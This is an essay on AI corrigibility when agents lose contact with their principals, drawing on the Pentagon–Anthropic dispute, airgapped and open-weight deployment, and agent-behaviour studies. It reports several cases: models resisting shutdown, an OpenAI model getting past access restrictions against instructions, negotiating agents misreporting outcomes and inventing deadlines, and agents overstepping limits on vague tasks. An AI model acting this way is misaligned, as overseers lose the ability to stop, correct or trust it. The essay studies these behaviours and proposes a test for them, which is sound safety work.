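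Replacement can also be slow. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products across the department, even though Hegseth had declared the matter urgent. Replacing one model in one system should take much less time, but operators can't recall a model quickly if they don't know which of their systems depend on it. The D.C. majority accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic completely to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

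Operators can prepare by keeping a list of those systems and having an approved substitute ready. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. A substitute removes the old model's flaws but brings its own, which the operators will know less about, so they may do better to keep the old model if its flaw is minor.

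A corrigible AI could make itself easier to replace by recording its errors and doubts in a form that officials could check and release, and by helping its operators find the systems that depend on it. It would do nothing to make replacement harder. It shouldn't look for its own way to contact the developer, even to report a serious flaw, because its operators have deliberately cut off that contact.

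### Who the principal is

The government holds that the military alone should direct an AI on a military network. After an earlier ruling in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk, *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's case, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

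Anthropic claims a right to set limits on what it sells, but not a right to direct military operations. Amodei said in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

If such a limit is set by contract, the model still obeys an officer who breaches it, and lawyers argue about the breach later. A model trained to enforce the limit refuses the officer's order immediately, and nobody can ask the developer to reconsider in time.

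Whether that refusal is corrigible depends on who the principal is. A model that rejects a lawful Pentagon order is failing to defer if the Pentagon is its principal, but if Anthropic is, the model is following a standing instruction from a principal it can't contact. The two could also share the role, with Anthropic setting limits before delivery and the Pentagon's operators giving orders within them. The model then needs a rule for which of them prevails when they conflict, because it can't bring them together to resolve the conflict.

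The builders and operators have less reason to disagree about stopping Claude. Their dispute is about which tasks Claude will perform, and Anthropic's published constitution already says Claude should not resist shutdown. The builders can therefore give the operators an unconditional power to stop Claude while the two sides still disagree about refusals.

According to the D.C. majority, the Pentagon fears that an overly constrained model will shut down during an operation and cause it to fail, while Anthropic fears that an unconstrained model will hallucinate targets for lethal force. An agent that has lost contact could make either error. An airgap prevents neither, and it can't contain the harm once an officer has acted on a hallucinated target.

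The majority held that the President and the Secretary of War must balance these risks. That settles who decides under this law, at least for now, but it doesn't make the model more reliable. A refusal that operators know about in advance is much less dangerous than one they discover in battle, because they can assign the task to a person or another system. Whoever the principal is, the developer should therefore tell the operators before deployment which tasks it has trained the model to refuse.

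### Released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up more control than one that delivers a model to a closed network. Anyone can download, run, copy and retrain the weights, including to remove safety behaviour. The developer has no complete list of who has a copy. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but each holder decides whether to do so.

A developer can cut off access to a model that it runs as an online service. On 12 June 2026, the US government reportedly imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off access to both that day, according to Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. If Anthropic had released the weights, it could have taken down its download page, but copies people already had would have kept working.

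Suppose 10,000 people hold copies of a flawed model, and half of those who still have it switch to the corrected version each month. About 156 flawed copies remain after six months, and two or three after a year. But some holders may want the flaw, perhaps because it lets them do something the corrected version refuses to do. If 1 percent of them do, about 100 copies will remain indefinitely. Announcing the flaw can make matters worse by telling these holders that their copies have it.

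The person running each copy may still be able to correct it. A corrigible copy accepts that person's instructions, whether the person is a hospital administrator or a thief, and the developer can't later remove a holder who turns out to be a bad choice of principal. The developer's last chance to correct the model itself is before release, so a flaw that testing misses matters much more here than in an online service.

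Released weights solve one of the Pentagon's problems, because no supplier can withdraw a model that its users already have, and users with enough skill can inspect and retrain it without asking anyone. An isolated operator may therefore be better able to repair an open-weight model than a supplier's closed one. The drawback is that everyone else can also keep, inspect and retrain the model.

### Comparing the arrangements

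The times in this table run from the moment someone notices an error, and they are rough.

| Deployment | How far an error can reach | Time to correct it | Who can correct it | Work that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Anywhere the AI's tools and users can reach | Minutes to stop, often days or more to repair | The developer for everyone, and each customer for its own use | Almost anything, including work that needs live information |
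| Airgap with local operators | The closed network, and decisions that rely on the AI | Minutes to stop, but perhaps no repair | The operators | Analysis, writing and programming with information already inside |
| Airgap with periodic updates | The closed network, and decisions that rely on the AI | Minutes to stop, weeks or months to repair | The operators can stop it, and the developer can repair the next version | The same work, with newer models and information |
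| Unattended remote system | Its equipment and surroundings | At least one message delay, and much longer if the link fails | The principal, while the link works | Tasks planned in advance, and others whose errors the principal can tolerate |
| Released weights | Anywhere any holder allows | Minutes for one copy, perhaps never for all | Each holder, for that holder's copy | Anything a holder wants, including work the developer would forbid |

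On work that doesn't need the outside world, an airgapped AI with attentive operators loses little usefulness, and the operators can still stop it quickly. Regular updates also let them repair it. When a system is unattended, its principal can neither stop it quickly nor repair it, and so has to rely much more on what the AI does by default when it receives no instructions.

A one-way link could shorten the wait for repairs. Some secure networks use hardware that carries data in but not out, so a developer could deliver a patch within minutes without giving the AI a way to send anything outside. But the developer would get no reports back, and the customer would have to trust it not to send a harmful patch or an unwanted stop command. The Pentagon would be unlikely to take that risk with a supplier it distrusts. It could test every patch before letting it through, but a flawed model would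 then keep running, or stay switched off, until the tests were finished.

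## How current AI agents behave when nobody answers

Most evidence about how current AI agents behave when nobody answers is indirect. Developers have data on agents whose users are available, and in a few experiments, agents' questions go unanswered.

### How long agents work between contacts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An agent taking one action a second would take 2,700 actions in 45 minutes, slightly more than the agent near Mars takes during one exchange with Earth.

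Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupt 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, is to correct Claude or give it technical context it lacks. Experienced users let Claude run without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, which they can't do if their instructions don't reach Claude.

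Only 0.8 percent of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its wider customer base appeared irreversible, so a late correction would probably be good enough for most of what agents do today. But that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of a million. Anthropic used Claude to classify the data. It also acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Because Claude's turn ends when it asks a question, the study can't show what Claude would do if nobody answered.

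### Questions that get no reply

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose questions never got an answer. They made six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, with the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions either vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory), for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and broke none of the original limits.

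| What the agent was given | Finished | Kept within the limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents in the last row never received the limits they broke, so the zero doesn't show disobedience. The row for vague limits is more worrying, because those agents had some indication that a restriction applied and still broke it in more than half of the runs.

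An agent has an obvious reason to ask about a missing goal, because it can't get far without one, but it can finish a job without knowing its limits and may never notice that they were missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only about 3 when the limits were. They advise users to state permitted actions and data access first, which seems especially useful for a principal who is about to lose contact.

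Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness. Across the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. In some of the unfinished runs, the agent was sensibly waiting for an answer. But each run lasted at most five minutes, so the results don't show whether an agent would have kept waiting for a day.

### What agents do when they guess

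In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage coding agents do when they guess wrong. They gave the agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of a codebase or rolling back a release, and let them act without confirmation. The 32 wordings of each job varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in how far a mistake would spread.

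When the instruction identified the target exactly, agents acted in 70.9 percent of runs, and in 67.9 percent of those runs they did the right thing and nothing more. With the vaguest targets, agents still acted in 59.5 percent of runs, but they did the right thing and nothing more in only 8.6 percent of those runs and affected something they shouldn't have in 75.1 percent.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). Harms's default depends on an agent being more careful about what its principal can't undo, and these agents showed little sign of that.

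When agents acted, they acted on a wrong target or went too far in 56 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and harness. That amounts to 27 to 46 percent of all runs. These figures aren't accident rates for ordinary work, because only one wording in 32 was fully explicit. The test also used older or smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku asked a question in about 40 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent.

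When instructions are incomplete, an agent can recover much of its lost performance by asking questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed necessary details from tasks that models could already do. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original at least once in three attempts. It solved 47 of the incomplete versions without help and 78 when it could question a simulated user.

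Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was busy and didn't want to be disturbed over minor details. Being able to ask raised its average progress score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so the busy user's answers helped more per question but less in total. The model asked less partly because the "busy" prompt also included an instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. A principal who warns an agent that contact will be difficult may cause it to guess more, unless the principal also specifies which guesses are acceptable.

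Asking better questions may not help an agent much once it loses contact with its users. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) divides the skill of clarifying a task into noticing that something is missing, asking for it and using the answer, and an isolated agent can do only the first. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models ask about everything or ask vague questions. Their training method rewards a question more when the user's reply makes a correct answer more likely. This teaches a model to ask well, but not what to do when no reply comes.

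### A user who drops out

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a principal who leaves partway through. Its agents negotiated for a simulated user in seven games, such as selling a bicycle. In one condition, the user discussed the negotiation with the agent beforehand, then gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

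| User's involvement | Change in payout | Games with misconduct toward the user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Takes part only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Gives only stock replies | −0.3% | 8.6% |

The payouts are relative to those of an agent that had only a written description of its user's wishes. One conversation at the start provided about half the benefit of having the user stay involved, which is encouraging for standing instructions.

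The misconduct consisted of misreporting the negotiation, claiming actions the agent hadn't taken, and inventing deadlines. In one game, an agent told its passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system". False reports matter more when the principal has been away, because the principal may have no other information about what happened. Rates varied widely between models. With a fully involved user, Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported in 46 percent of games and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.3 percent.

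A stock reply differs from silence, though, because it shows the agent in these games that someone is still reading, and the agent needs that person's consent to close a deal.

### A long run that ignored an instruction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave it a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly and told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The benchmark's own instructions were to post results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up.

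OpenAI could stop the model and soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. OpenAI reports other attempts by the model to get around controls meant to contain it.

Cora would have resolved this conflict easily, because her principal had told her where to post and the benchmark's authors were not her principal. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't say that forgetting caused the GitHub post. Still, a principal who relies on standing instructions has reason to run a local program that regularly repeats them to the agent, since the program needs no outside link.

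OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. If the user can't be reached, a paused agent stays paused. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is the company's own account, and it gives no failure rate.

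### Obeying a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published experiments in 2025 on whether models allow themselves to be shut down. The models worked through a series of simple problems on a computer. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. As Thorstad explains, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

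OpenAI's o3 model prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nothing told it to allow one, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions said to allow itself to be shut down. In later versions of the experiment with other models and prompts, models resisted shutdown in up to 97 percent of runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models may simply have been unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing shutdown took priority. When they told the models that allowing shutdown did, the resistance they had observed disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues still found some resistance with clearer instructions. Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and he is reluctant to draw strong conclusions about cases where both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

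The models in these experiments received the warning, so the results are weak evidence of how agents behave when no message arrives. They are more relevant to an end date that the agent enforces itself, because the agents in the experiments could also alter the shutdown script with nobody there to stop them. Even the lower rate for o3 would be too high for such an end date. An agent with a 7 percent chance of ignoring each end date would have about an even chance of ignoring at least one of ten.

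### Work on Harms's proposal

None of these experiments involves a model trained to have corrigibility as its only goal. According to Wilbin's summary of the October 2025 interview, Harms complained that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested it.

Potham and Harms had already outlined such work. They would train models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters on examples of corrigible behaviour, then test whether the models accept shutdown and new goals, disclose their uncertainty and handle ambiguous orders well. Their sample training text replaces "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because models associate the original with unhelpful ideas such as balancing the interests of many people. In one sample, the agent shuts a refrigerator door that someone left open and tells its principal, in case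 it was open for a reason. The agenda includes tests of whether corrigibility weakens over long operation, but none in which the principal is absent.

Hudson ran experiments in simple simulated grid worlds and by giving instructions to language models, and reports corrigible behaviour in both. The experiments test Hudson's own method of making a goal accept updates, so they don't show whether training on Harms's single goal would work.

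### A test that removes the principal

Huang and colleagues score agents on both work and restraint, but nobody answers the agents at any point. In Pan and colleagues' test, the user withdraws after the start but still replies. A more direct test would give an agent a principal who answers, remove that principal halfway through a job, and score what the agent does next.

The job could be several hours of reorganising a company's files. Researchers would plant a few decisions in the second half:

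- a doubtful deletion that the principal could reverse, and another that would be permanent
- a faster method that the order doesn't cover
- a transfer that would corrupt data if the agent stopped in the middle
- a fault in the message channel that the agent could repair
- a finished list, with obvious further work nobody has asked for

In one version of the experiment, the principal would keep answering throughout. In a second, the principal would announce an absence and a return time, and in a third, the principal would stop replying without warning. The researchers would run the last two both with and without standing instructions. They would also need a version in which software halts the agent as soon as contact ends, to measure how valuable the result is if the agent does nothing more.

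If *V* is the value of the finished work to the principal minus any harm, the share of usefulness that survives the loss of contact is

(*V*<sub>alone</sub> − *V*<sub>halted</sub>) / (*V*<sub>answered</sub> − *V*<sub>halted</sub>)

Suppose the job is worth 90 with a principal who answers, 40 if the agent halts when contact ends, and 75 if it carries on alone. By carrying on, the agent adds 35 of the 50 points it could have added over halting, or 70 percent. A negative percentage would mean that the principal would have been better off with the automatic halt.

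Restraint needs a separate score, because a reckless agent may get a good result by luck. Ji and colleagues compare the state of the system before and after each run instead of relying on the agent's own account. *AgentHabit* (2026) has useful categories for how agents handle missing information, including asking and waiting, going ahead while asking, and going ahead with or without flagging the assumptions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) doesn't count a warning given after a consequential action as holding back. It also excludes system errors, so that a crash isn't counted as caution.

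When contact returned, the principal would reverse one of the agent's choices to see whether the agent complied, and compare the agent's report with the log.

The most informative result might be that an agent behaved well while its principal answered and overstepped only after the replies stopped. Good behavior under supervision would then be poor evidence of how an agent behaves alone. If standing instructions prevented the oversteps, principals could do much of the remaining work by writing better instructions. If they didn't, the agent would need different training or limits it couldn't override. An agent that halted at every doubt would score little better than the automatic halt, and it could corrupt the data in the transfer.

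The test would need many runs. Even if an agent made no forbidden permanent deletions in 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 such runs. An agent might also guess that the silence was a test and behave better than usual. Researchers could reduce that problem by scheduling some of the outages during real but low-stakes work. OpenAI found its long-running model's failures during limited internal use of this kind, after its existing evaluations had missed them.
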